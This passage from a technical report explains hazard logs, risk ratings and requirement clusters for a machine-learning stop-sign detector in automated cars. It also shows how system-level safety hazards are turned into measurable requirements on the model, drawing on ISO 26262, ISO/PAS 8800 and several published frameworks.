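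To close an entry, the team must confirm that the controls are complete, cite the evidence and record why the remaining risk is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), meaning that further reduction would take disproportionate effort. Until then, the ALARP argument is provisional. A plan to collect foggy images is therefore not enough to close H1-1. Nobody deletes an entry. If one turns out to be irrelevant, the administrator closes it as "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and adds the justification, so that later readers can challenge it.

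### A log for the stop-sign detector

The example log below takes its severity scale from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Hazard Log Template*. On this scale, 1 is a nuisance, 4 is a serious injury or major damage, and 5 is an accident, a death or the destruction of equipment. The likelihood scale is invented for a fleet of 10,000 cars. On it, 5 means at least once a month, 4 at least once a year, 3 at least once in ten years, 2 at least once in a hundred years, and 1 less often. It measures how often the consequence occurs, because most cars that run a stop sign hit nobody. The team multiplies severity by likelihood and treats a score of 12 or more as intolerable.

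| ID | Hazard and context | Cause | Consequence | Initial risk | Controls | Residual risk | Control owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1-1 | Enters junction without stopping; rural road, fog | Detector misses the sign | Collision with crossing traffic | 5 × 4 = 20 | Foggy training images; map of signs | 5 × 2 = 10 | Data lead; map lead | Open |
| H1-2 | Enters junction without stopping; fast road | Compressed model finds distant signs too late | Collision with crossing traffic | 5 × 3 = 15 | Repeat all safety tests on the compressed model | 5 × 1 = 5 | Deployment lead | Open |
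| H1-3 | Enters junction without stopping; busy town | Full object database discards the sign | Collision with crossing traffic | 5 × 3 = 15 | Keep the sign until the car has stopped or left | 5 × 1 = 5 | Software lead | Closed |
| H2-1 | Brakes hard without cause; town | Detector reports a sign on an advertising board | Rear-end collision with injuries | 4 × 4 = 16 | Boards in the training set; wait for three detections in a row | 4 × 2 = 8 | Data lead | Open |
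| H2-2 | Stops without cause; motorway | Detector places the exit road's sign on the main carriageway | Rear-end collision at speed | 5 × 3 = 15 | Compare the sign with the road type on the map | 5 × 1 = 5 | Map lead | Open |
| H3-1 | Stops across a pedestrian crossing; low speed | Detector places the sign too far ahead | Car hits a pedestrian | 4 × 3 = 12 | Use the painted stop line to fix the position | 4 × 2 = 8 | Perception lead | Open |

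The first number in each identifier stands for the hazard, so the team can find everything that might send the car into a junction. The residual ratings in the open entries are only forecasts. The Ministry of Defence requires reports from the log to separate controls that are in place from those still planned. Without that distinction, this table would be much too reassuring.

H1-2 comes from compressing the model, a step that is easy to overlook. A model trained on large computers is often too slow on the car's computer, so engineers compress it, for instance by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. The rounding changes some outputs. If distant signs make up 2 per cent of the test set, a fall in their recall from 90 to 80 per cent lowers overall recall by only 0.2 percentage points. A team that tested only the original model would miss the drop entirely.

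A control for one hazard can also make another worse. The rule requiring three detections in a row is meant to stop the car braking for advertisements, but it delays the car's response to real signs. At ten images a second, waiting for two extra images takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 80 km/h travels more than 4 metres. In fog, the detector may never find the sign three times in a row. The team therefore has to link H2-1 to H1-1 and rate both again after any change to this rule.

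### From a missed sign back to the data

"Detector misses the sign" is too vague a cause to act on. To trace H1-1 further, the team keeps asking why and checks each answer before moving on. In this invented case, it finds the following:

1. The car entered the junction because its object database contained no stop sign. The test car's recordings confirm this.
2. The database had no sign because the detector reported none. When engineers replay the images, the detector misses the sign every time, so the fault is not in the database.
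3. The detector missed the sign because of the fog. It finds the same sign in clear images and loses it when engineers add artificial fog.
4. The training set has 240 foggy images out of 60,000, or 0.4 per cent. That is close to the share of fog on the road, but the images come from two mornings and show only a few different signs.
5. In 150 of the 240 images, the distant signs have no label box. The instructions told labellers to skip any sign they could not read.

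Because of the fifth finding, the team has to correct the labelling instructions and relabel the old images before it collects new ones. An unlabelled sign counts as background during training, so the algorithm penalises the model for detecting it. If the team had stopped at the fourth finding and collected 5,000 more foggy images under the same instructions, it would probably have trained the detector to ignore signs in fog more consistently.

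### A cause entered as a hazard

Teams new to this work often write "insufficient data" in the hazard column. It belongs under causes, and misplacing it makes the risk rating unreliable.

The severity of a gap in a data set depends on what the car does as a result. If the team has not recorded that, it has to guess the severity. Almost any gap could eventually lead to a death, so every data problem tends to get a 5. Likelihood is also poorly defined. The gap already exists, which suggests a likelihood of 5, so the entry scores 25 even if the gap matters at only three junctions.

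A team can also make the opposite error and understate a risk by splitting one hazard into several entries. Suppose four causes can each make the car run a stop sign and hit someone, and each does so once in 20 years across the fleet. If the team enters them as four hazards, each has a likelihood of 2 and a rating of 10, which is below the limit. Together, they cause a collision every five years, which has a likelihood of 3 and a rating of 15, so the team would have accepted an intolerable risk. It should therefore add up the frequencies of all entries that share a hazard, then rate the total and compare that rating with the limit.

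Recording a cause as a hazard also makes it easier to close the entry too early. For example, a team might close "insufficient foggy images" once it has added the images, even if the car still doesn't stop in fog.

### The AI Hazard Management framework

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) adds to the confusion by using "hazard" for what this report calls a hazard cause. Its framework, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, is built on a list of 24 "AI hazards", defined as the underlying causes that keep a system from performing its intended function. The list includes incorrect data labels, insufficient data representation, overfitting and data drift, which is a gradual change in the inputs a system receives.

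Each item has three labels. The first lists the stages of development or use in which the problem can arise. The second gives the problem's mode, which is technical, socio-technical or procedural. Technical problems can be measured, socio-technical ones also need judgement about social values, and procedural ones come from people's decisions and need a documented justification. The third label shows whether the problem concerns the AI software or the whole application, which helps in deciding who should deal with it.

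At each stage, the team selects the relevant items and records why it left out the others. It then chooses a metric and an acceptance limit for each item, or has a second person review the item if it can't be measured. If an item fails, the team applies a remedy, reassesses the item, and checks that the remedy has not made something else worse. The cycle ends when every item meets its limit or the team concludes that this is impossible, in which case it needs additional safeguards.

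The test case was a neural network that monitors power grids for a type of ground fault that is hard to detect and can start wildfires. It reads voltage and current over time and alerts a human operator. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours, and worked through four of the 24 items. For robustness, they planned to test the network on disturbed measurements and retrain it if its performance fell too far. For data drift, they planned regular comparisons between new data and the training data. For transparency, the remedy was a dashboard that shows operators the data behind each alert.

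They dismissed the fourth item, discriminative data bias, because the network uses only voltage and current. This reason is weaker than it looks, since they also note in discussing data drift that the network may not perform equally well in different locations. People living where it performs worse would face a higher risk of fire. The framework requires a written reason for every exclusion, so a reviewer can at least find this one and challenge it.

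Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the case showed the framework's effectiveness, but they report no measurements from before and after its use. The interviews show only that people can follow the steps. The list is still a useful prompt for the causes column, although its developers acknowledge that it is incomplete. For example, it has no item for compression, and the nearest item is missing hardware requirements.

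### Why likelihood is hard to estimate

Engineers can use records of similar connectors to estimate how often a connector will fail. A model's errors, however, are repeatable, so they are closer to *systematic failures*, which the European Commission's railway regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), defines as failures that occur repeatedly under particular inputs or conditions. The Ministry of Defence's suggested log format requires a predicted probability only for the random part of a hazard. For the systematic part, it relies on design rules that become stricter as the risk rises. A log in this format therefore has no obvious place to record the detector's miss rate in fog.

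The stop-sign team can still estimate a likelihood by multiplying frequencies. Suppose the fleet makes 20 million approaches to stop signs a year, and one in 200 of them is in fog. That gives 100,000 foggy approaches. If the detector misses the sign in one in 100 of those, cars run 1,000 stop signs a year. If crossing traffic is close enough for a collision in one in 100 of those cases, there are ten collisions a year. Entry H1-1 records this frequency as a likelihood of 4.

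The miss rate is the least certain estimate. If it is one in ten, the likelihood rises to 5. Misses may also cluster at a few junctions, in which case the fleet average would understate the risk to drivers who use them. The team should separately record how often the conditions occur and how often the detector fails in them, because retraining may change the failure rate but not the weather.

### The classes in ISO 26262

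ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions, avoids part of this problem by not rating how often a component fails. Engineers rate severity from S0 to S3, exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation) from E1 to E4, and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm) from C0 to C3. A table converts these ratings into either an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D (the strictest) or *quality management* (QM), for which ordinary quality processes are enough.

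When no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and 6 or less is QM. A driverless car that fails to brake at a stop sign would probably get S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D.

A driver who remains responsible for the car lowers the controllability rating, and perception software can then be rated QM. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such software can still affect safety, contrary to what some engineers assume. Its example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The team, all from the chip maker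 Qualcomm, rated this S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and therefore gives QM.

Under ISO 21448, the standard for harm without malfunction, engineers still have to assess the remaining risk, however rare the situation is, because severity and controllability are both above zero. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, without doing this assessment, that the risk exceeds the acceptable limit, and they derive further requirements from that assumption. Their example shows that a QM rating doesn't remove the need to assess the remaining risk, but it provides no evidence of how often QM software causes unsafe behaviour.

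The QM rating was also borderline, since one step up in any of the three ratings would have produced ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues themselves note that drivers may not know on which roads the feature is safe, which is a reason to rate controllability as C3. A team can record the ASIL in its hazard log, but it should not treat a QM rating as a reason to close an entry.

### Which rules require a record

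In the European Union, a Commission regulation requires anyone who proposes a significant change to the railway to keep a hazard record containing every reasonably foreseeable hazard, even those too minor to analyse further. The record must also name the organisation that manages each hazard. An independent body assesses the work, and the proposer declares in writing that all identified risks are under control. If a change is not significant, the proposer need only document why. Novelty is one of the criteria for significance, so a railway would find it hard to justify classifying its first learned obstacle detector as not significant.

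In British defence projects, the log must be available to safety auditors and regulators, and the Ministry of Defence warns that it could be used in legal proceedings.

DCB0129 is an English health service standard for manufacturers of health IT. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, it requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, both reviewed by a clinical safety officer. NHS England's supplier requirements, *Clinical Safety*, add that the log must show each hazard's life cycle, with version control or timestamps.

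NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standard, which is weaker than a legal duty to comply with it. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a duty to comply to be imposed, including on IT suppliers, and future revisions of the standard will probably use these powers. NHS buyers already check compliance. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the standard's official page, still listed it as active in August 2026. A consultation on revising it closed on 11 September, after focus groups had named the governance of AI as a gap.

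The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify known and foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, take measures against them and judge the remaining risk acceptable, according to *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025). A hazard log is a natural way to document this work. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

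The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable risks, including those from AI inside a machine. It also determines which machines fall under the AI Act's high-risk duties. Wolny and colleagues explain that an AI safety component is high-risk if it needs an outside conformity assessment. A component that keeps learning in use always needs one. A fixed model that detects people near a saw may need one only while no harmonised standard covers it, so its legal duties could depend on when a standard is adopted. Their analysis predates the 2026 amendments, so manufacturers need to check it against the amended act.

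## How hazards are grouped into clusters of requirements

An engineer can deal with the six entries in the example log one at a time, but the log for a complete automated car may hold hundreds of causes. If a team wrote separate requirements for each cause, the requirements for foggy, snowy and low-sun images would be scattered, although the same person will collect all the images. Teams therefore group the causes and write requirements for each group. A *requirement cluster* is a group of safety requirements that act on the same part of the work. For a learned detector, most requirements fall into four clusters: data, labelling, testing, and monitoring in operation.

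Grouping hazards is worthwhile because causes and controls don't match one to one. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine "safety concerns" about neural networks that interpret a car's surroundings, and ten ways to mitigate them. Its table links the two lists in 24 places. Reliable confidence information, which signals to the rest of the car when the network is probably wrong, helps with five of the nine concerns, and testing helps with four. Four concerns depend on a single mitigation each. For example, only the rules for dividing images between training and testing protect against test images that are near-copies of training images. Engineers who read the log row by row would find it hard to see which mitigations address several concerns and which concerns depend on only one mitigation.

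Each cluster also has one owner and mostly one kind of evidence. The data lead shows which conditions the images cover, and the labelling lead shows how often two labellers agree. Data and labelling are separate clusters here because different people usually do the two jobs, and an image can meet the data requirements but have its bounding box in the wrong place. Most published schemes treat labelling as part of data.

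### Sorting the log

The team first tags every cause with the stage of work where it arises and each stage where someone can control it. These stages often differ. The team traced H1-1, the sign missed in fog, to an instruction telling labellers to skip signs they couldn't read. That cause arises in labelling, and the labelling lead can remove it. A tester can also catch it, and if nobody does, a monitor that slows the car in fog can still limit the harm.

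Some causes need several stage labels. Schnitzer and colleagues assign four of their five to an inadequate specification of the operational design domain. They advise dealing with each cause as early as possible. That is clearly right for H1-1, because relabelling 150 images costs far less than recalling cars.

Next, the team merges duplicate causes. For example, participants in a HAZOP workshop may have written "fog missing from training set" and a tester "low recall in fog, too few examples" for the same cause. The team can treat two entries as duplicates if one fix would remove both. "Too few foggy signs" and "foggy signs without boxes" stay separate because they need different work from different people, even though they have much the same effect on the detector. A merged cause keeps its links to all the hazards it came from.

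*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) revises the list by Willers and colleagues and separates two similar causes for a related reason. The images that reach a detector can change because the world changes, as when electric scooters appeared on the roads, or because the manufacturer uses a different camera. The same software might detect both changes, but the manufacturer can prevent only the second.

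Each cluster's owner then writes requirements for the causes in it, and a single requirement may cover a dozen of them. Finally, the team checks that every cause of every hazard leads to at least one requirement and that every requirement traces back to a hazard. A requirement with no hazard may be unnecessary, or its hazard may be missing from the log, so the team should find out which before deleting the requirement.

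### Pereira and Thomas's catalogue

A team can take the first tag from an existing catalogue. *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pereira and Thomas, 2020) lists what can go wrong at each stage of building and using a learned component. Its example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a factory floor. The last column of the table below applies the catalogue to the stop-sign detector instead.

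| Stage | What Pereira and Thomas list | A stop-sign case |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Incomplete definition of the data; wrong objective function; inadequate performance measure; incomplete test requirements; inadequate safe operating values | The objective treats a missed stop sign and a missed parking sign as equally bad |
| Data management | Inadequate distribution; too little data; bias; irrelevant data; poor quality, including wrong labels | Almost every stop sign in the training set stands in sunshine |
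| Model development | Unsuitable model; bias from the algorithm; badly chosen parameters; performance measure that doesn't match the requirements; error rate; lack of interpretability | Engineers pick a small network to save computing time, and it can't make out distant signs |
| Testing | Incomplete tests; unrepresentative test data | No test image shows a sign behind a branch |
| Deployment | Different computing platform; changed operating environment; undetected wrong outputs; continued learning in use | The detector is confident in a wrong answer, and no check stops it |

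The 22 entries that Pereira and Thomas list as hazards are hazard causes, because none of them is a state of the whole vehicle. They concede that lack of interpretability may not be a hazard, but include it because engineers who can't interpret a model have more trouble finding where it fails.

Three mistakes appear twice in the catalogue, once where someone makes them and once where they take effect, so each pair of entries needs merging before the catalogue is used. In the first, an engineer chooses an unsuitable performance measure while writing the requirements, and training later optimises the model for the wrong thing. In the second, incomplete test requirements lead to incomplete tests. In the third, badly chosen safe operating values (the limits within which the system trusts an output) let wrong outputs through in operation. If the stop-sign team logged the two entries in a pair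 as separate causes, it would probably assign them to two owners, who might each wait for the other to act.

The two entries in a pair don't match perfectly. Tests can be incomplete even when the requirements for them are good, because nobody can test every possible image. The team should therefore merge only what the two entries share.

Deliberate attacks also come up at two stages. Under deployment, Pereira and Thomas list an attacker's actions as one reason inputs in operation can differ from those used in development. They also discuss attacks under data management, because the data set should already contain examples of such inputs. The team should log attacks as one cause with two tags: deployment, where they arise, and data management, where engineers can prepare for them.

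### Other ways to group

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the lifecycle into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. It has no separate stage for requirements. Requirements come from the design of the whole system, and engineers turn them into pass criteria during verification. The four stages work well for sorting assurance methods, which was the survey's purpose, but less well for sorting causes of hazards, because a requirement that was wrong from the start has no obvious place.

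AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, adds two stages before these four. According to *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), engineers first decide which of the system's safety requirements the ML component has to satisfy, allowing for any backup from other parts of the system or from people. They then translate these into requirements on the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an ML component in a pedestrian emergency brake, reports that the six stages produce 34 pieces of evidence.

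AMLAS sorts activities and evidence, so a single cause can pass through several stages. In the stop-sign example by Paterson and colleagues, engineers may go back after a failure during verification to change the robustness requirements and then collect more data. The method also assumes that the car's engineers have identified the right safety requirements. Paterson and colleagues state this assumption in the safety argument, where a reviewer can question it.

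ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers similar topics. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a road-sign detector. It works through four phases: setting the safety requirements, designing the AI system, preparing the data, and verification and validation. Each phase has objectives, rules and a list of documents to produce.

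The example starts with three safety requirements, on missed, false and misplaced stop signs. These lead to two requirements on the model, one for performance and one for robustness, and then to five on the data. One of the data requirements is that each labelling box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Fog appears in three of the phases, as a condition in the robustness requirement, as a gap to look for in the data, and as a difficult case for verification.

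The specification's tracing rules are stricter than a simple grouping. Each refined safety requirement must trace back either to something outside the AI system, such as a requirement placed on it or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. Data requirements must trace to the safety requirements. If the detector fails to meet its requirements in some conditions, such as fog, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the larger system, so the data lead can't decide alone that the data is good enough.

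Abrecht and colleagues group concerns by the source of the problem, partly to make it easier to assign work to teams. They expand the nine concerns to fourteen and sort them into four categories: the open world, data, the characteristics of neural networks, and analysis and evaluation. These concerns are also causes, and they don't always lead to incorrect behavior. In one of their examples, a network misclassifies an unfamiliar sign as another sign, but both require drivers to stop, so the car still behaves correctly.

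The schemes agree about some causes and differ over others:

| Cause | Pereira and Thomas | Schnitzer and colleagues | Abrecht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Data management | Data collection and preparation | Data |
| A loss function that ignores severity | Requirements | Scoping; modelling | Network characteristics |
| Rare cases | Data management | Data collection and preparation; modelling | Open world; evaluation |
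| Roads change after release | Data management; deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | Open world |

The loss function, the quantity that training minimises, is the hardest item to assign to a group. Pereira and Thomas place it with the requirements, because that is where someone decides what counts as an error. Ashmore and colleagues place it in model learning, because that is where an engineer constructs it. Abrecht and colleagues list it among the network's characteristics but note that it also partially specifies the intended behaviour. Each placement is reasonable, but a team that takes its requirements checklist from one source and its model checklist from another can end up with the loss function on neither.

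### The matrix for a sign missed in fog

The stop-sign team can do the two-way check with a matrix that has a row for each cause, a column for each cluster, and an extra column for controls elsewhere in the car. The team needs the extra column because four of the eight controls in the example log do not involve the detector's data, labels, tests or monitoring. One of these four is the rule that stops the object database from discarding a sign. The matrix below shows four of the six log entries, with invented requirements.

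| Entry and cause | Data | Labelling | Testing | Monitoring | Elsewhere in the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1-1: foggy images show only a few signs | R-12: more signs, on more foggy days | – | R-31: separate results for fog | R-38: slow the car if fog is thicker than in the tests | R-40: map of signs |
| H1-1: distant signs in fog have no box | – | R-21: a box for every sign, legible or not, in training and test images | R-31 | R-38 | R-40 |
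| H1-2: compressed model finds distant signs too late | – | – | R-33: repeat all safety tests on the compressed model | – | – |
| H1-3: full database discards the sign | – | – | – | – | R-42: keep the sign until the car has stopped or left |
| H2-1: detector reports a sign on an advertising board | R-14: boards in the training set | – | – | – | R-41: three detections in a row |

H1-1 now has requirements from all four clusters. Its original log entry listed only R-12, R-31 and R-40. The team had already found the missing boxes but had no requirement to correct them, and nobody would have noticed that gap from the entry alone. In the matrix, the gap appears as an empty row under labelling, which R-21 now fills. R-38 is also new and covers fog worse than any in the test images.

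The other rows have gaps as well. For H2-1, the team requires advertising boards in the training set but doesn't require a test of whether the detector has learned to ignore them. H1-2 has only one requirement, which will show that the compressed model has become worse at finding distant signs but won't improve it. An empty cell isn't always a fault, since better labels, for example, can't help with a full database.

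Each column lists one owner's work. The testing lead can see from R-31 and R-33 that the fog tests must also cover the compressed model, and can plan one set of tests instead of two.

### Problems that fall between clusters

R-21 mentions test images because a labelling problem can also make the test results wrong. Suppose the fog tests contain 100 distant stop signs, and labellers following the old instruction put boxes around only the 40 they could read. The detector finds 36 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. The test report gives a recall of 90 per cent (36 of 40), but the true recall is 48 per cent (48 of 100). The report also counts the 12 correct detections without boxes as false positives. The labellers followed their instructions and the testers ran the test that R-31 requires, so both owners could reasonably say they had done their jobs.

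A remedy in one cluster can also cause harm in another. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that making a model more robust may lower its overall performance. In the stop-sign project, adding thousands of foggy images might make the detector slightly worse on clear days, which are far more common. The testing lead therefore has to repeat the clear-weather tests even after a change aimed at fog.

Some causes of hazards, such as the loss function, belong to none of the four clusters. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a standard classification loss penalises every confusion between classes in the same way, although classifying a person as road is much more dangerous than classifying a bus as a truck. For the sign detector, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is worse than mistaking one warning sign for another. More images and better labels won't correct this. Pereira and Thomas observe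 that a wrong objective leads to harmful results even with perfect learning and infinite data. Testers may notice the effect if they count dangerous confusions separately, but they can't change how the model learns.

The list by Willers and colleagues had much the same gap, because it treated the training process as a black box. After feedback from engineers, Abrecht and colleagues added a concern about how the model is built, including its loss function. The stop-sign team could appoint a model lead to take on a fifth cluster, and that person would also be responsible for repairing the compressed model in H1-2. The team could instead make the safety lead responsible for anything that fits nowhere else, but a safety lead may not know enough about training to recognise a bad loss function.

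A cluster's requirements can all be met while the hazard remains uncontrolled. One of the data requirements in Hawkins's example calls for equal numbers of samples of every road sign in the UK regulations. The data contained too few images of certain wildlife warnings, so the example merges those signs into one class, which balances the classes without adding any images. The merger may be sensible, since a car would probably respond to a deer sign and a cattle sign in the same way. But the data requirement specifies only the number of samples, not how the car should respond to each sign.

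Another requirement in the example calls for samples of each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of which can't occur. A data lead could satisfy the wording with one image of each, but the detector would learn very little about fog from them. Stricter wording would help, but someone would still have to decide how many images are enough. Willers and colleagues call it an open question when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, because engineers often can't calculate how good a measured result must be to count as safe.

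For H1-1, the risk owner therefore needs an estimate of how often the car fails to stop at signs in fog with all the controls in place, including the map, in addition to the four reports of finished work. If that rate is too high, the entry stays open even if every cluster owner has met every requirement.

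## How a system hazard becomes a measurable requirement on a model

"The car shall stop at stop signs" is a requirement on the whole car, so the engineer who trains the stop-sign detector can't test for it with a set of images. She needs a target for the model, such as a minimum recall, and the safety lead needs reason to believe that a detector that meets it will keep the hazard acceptably rare. Researchers at the University of York have published two derivations of such targets from a hazard, one for a stop-sign detector and one for a system that keeps a car in its lane.

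### From missed signs to missed frames

Paterson and colleagues start by asking how many stop signs a car may miss. The limit could be based on a careful and competent human driver and expressed in misses per 1,000 miles. Engineers then need to know how many stop signs the car encounters in that distance. If they allow one miss in 100,000 miles (an invented figure) and the car encounters 50 signs per 1,000 miles, it may miss at most one sign in 5,000.

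In how many *frames*, the single images of the video, the detector must find each sign depends on the frame rate and on how the decision component uses the detections. How early the car needs them depends on its top speed and its braking on a bad road. From these factors, Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements on the detector:

- It shall detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
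- The probability that it reports a stop sign on the route where none exists shall be below 1 per cent in each frame.
- It shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They don't publish the calculation behind these values, but the values can be checked against stopping distances. From 80 km/h, a car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs 82 metres to stop, slightly more than the 80 metres available. At 4 metres per second squared it needs 62 metres, which leaves the detector 18 metres, or 0.8 seconds, to find the sign. On a faster or icier road, 80 metres would be too short, so the requirement applies only up to a certain speed and on certain road surfaces.

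The 95 per cent figure is harder to defend. At 50 km/h, the last 80 metres take 5.8 seconds, or about 170 frames at an assumed 30 frames a second. If the detector misses 5 per cent of them at random, it loses about nine frames per sign, and the car stops every time. But the detector also scores 95 per cent if it finds 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. That car runs one stop sign in 20, which is 250 times the invented limit of one in 5,000. Paterson and colleagues may intend "any stop sign" to apply to each sign separately, which would rule this out, but a test team that pools all its frames would still miss the problem.

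Pooling frames also gives slow approaches too much weight. An approach at 80 km/h contributes about 108 frames to the average. A car that queues for 30 seconds in front of a sign contributes 900, most of them easy, although it is in no danger of entering the junction at speed.

The 1 per cent limit on false detections allows the detector to report a sign that isn't there in about 1,080 frames per hour of driving, since an hour at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames. The hazard log's rule requiring three detections in a row reduces these errors to about one false sign in nine hours if they are scattered at random. But if advertising boards cause the errors, and each board triggers false detections for a second, the 1,080 frames come from 36 boards and the car brakes for each of them.

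### One score for three requirements

Developers commonly judge object detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP). Paterson and colleagues translate their three requirements into a single target for the model: its mAP for stop signs shall be no less than 0.90. Testers usually calculate the score like this:

1. For each reported box, they divide the area it shares with the true box by the area the two boxes cover together. This ratio is the *intersection over union* (IoU). If both boxes are 40 pixels square and one is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 square pixels and cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6.
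2. They count a report as correct if its IoU reaches a chosen limit, often 0.5.
3. They sort the reports by the confidence the detector assigned to them. Working down from the most confident, they recalculate precision and recall after each report.
4. They plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the *average precision*, which is 1 if the detector finds every sign before it makes its first false report.
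5. They average the result over all classes of object. With stop signs alone, there is only one class.

The score therefore combines missed signs, false reports and badly placed boxes, which is why Paterson and colleagues chose it. But a detector can do badly on one of these and make up for it on another. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false reports and never finds the rest, however low its confidence limit is set. Its average precision is 0.90, which meets the target, but it fails the requirement to detect signs in 95 per cent of frames, and a car using it will run stop signs. A second detector finds every sign but makes one false report for every nine correct ones at every confidence limit. It also scores about 0.90, but a car using it will brake for advertisements.

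Average precision also summarises the detector's performance across all confidence limits, but the car uses only one. If the engineers set that limit too high, a detector with an excellent score can still miss signs. And if every test image contains a stop sign, the score doesn't measure how often the detector falsely reports one on roads without any, where cars spend most of their time.

The position requirement is the hardest to translate, because IoU measures overlap between boxes in an image, not distance on the road. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this. They ask developers to calculate distances from the video images and show that a box that fails the model's target also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. To protect the car, developers have to show the converse, that every box that breaks the 1.2-metre limit fails the model's target. Otherwise, a box that misplaces a sign can still pass.

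Intersection over union (IoU) catches large sideways errors in a detected object's position but can miss large errors in distance. If the detector places a stop sign 75 centimetres wide 1.2 metres too far to one side, the reported box doesn't overlap the true one, so the IoU is zero and the detection counts as wrong. But suppose the car judges distance by the size of the box, and a sign 80 metres away is 9.4 pixels wide in the image. If the reported box is one pixel narrower and one pixel shorter than the true one, the car places the sign almost 10 metres too far away, even though the IoU is still about 0.8. A car that measures distance in another way, for example with lidar, may not have this weakness, so the team has to check its own design.

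Paterson and colleagues write that a single threshold can rarely represent safe performance and that engineers must consider several metrics. Their stop-sign example would be stronger if it followed this advice. Engineers could set separate limits for signs missed throughout an approach, false braking events per hour, and position error in metres, and use mean average precision (mAP) only to compare candidate models during training.

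### A lane detector and a form for requirements

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, give more of the steps between the system hazard and the model requirement. Their example is a car that steers itself along a lane of a US highway at 31 metres per second (112 km/h). A learned lane detector finds the painted markings in camera images, a lane tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, so a centred car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side.

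The car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states the general rule that if the car can meet a requirement only when its perception works, perception must fail no more often than the requirement allows the car to fail. Shahbeigi and colleagues allot perception 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a little under half of the rate allowed for the car.

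They count perception as failed when the error in the car's sideways position exceeds 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. When the detector finds no markings, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds. They later give this limit as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second, so the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

Shahbeigi and colleagues needed a new syntax to express these limits as requirements on the lane detector. An established template, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, produces sentences such as "when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the lane tracker". A tester can't tell from this how exact the positions must be or how often they may be wrong. The new syntax has a slot for each missing detail. The table fills in these slots for the stop-sign detector, using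 invented figures.

| Element | What it fixes | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD in which the requirement applies | Rural roads in fog, at up to 80 km/h |
| Condition | The situation that triggers it | A stop sign applies to the car's path |
| Metric | The quantity that testers measure | Longest run of correct detections |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The limit on that quantity | At least 3 frames |
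| Input number | The frames over which they measure it | All frames from 80 to 65 metres before the sign |
| Probability of failure | How often the detector may break the limit | Less than 1 in 5,000 approaches |
| Confidence | How certain the engineers must be | 95 per cent |

A detector that completely misses one sign in 20 fails this requirement, however many frames it gets right elsewhere. The confidence slot is the least settled, because Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as the share of the time a condition must hold and as the uncertainty about the requirement's figures, and leave the details to later work. The example uses it for uncertainty.

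Standard vision metrics don't capture this kind of requirement well because it describes a sequence of frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes a formal logic for statements about objects in space and time, so engineers can express these requirements mathematically and use them in automated testing.

### From the component to the model

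Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish requirements on the ML component, which describe what the lane detector must do for the tracker, from requirements on the model, which a developer can use in training and testing. They arrive at four targets for the model:

- *Accuracy*, the share of all answers that are correct, of at least 0.889. This includes correct answers that no marking is present.
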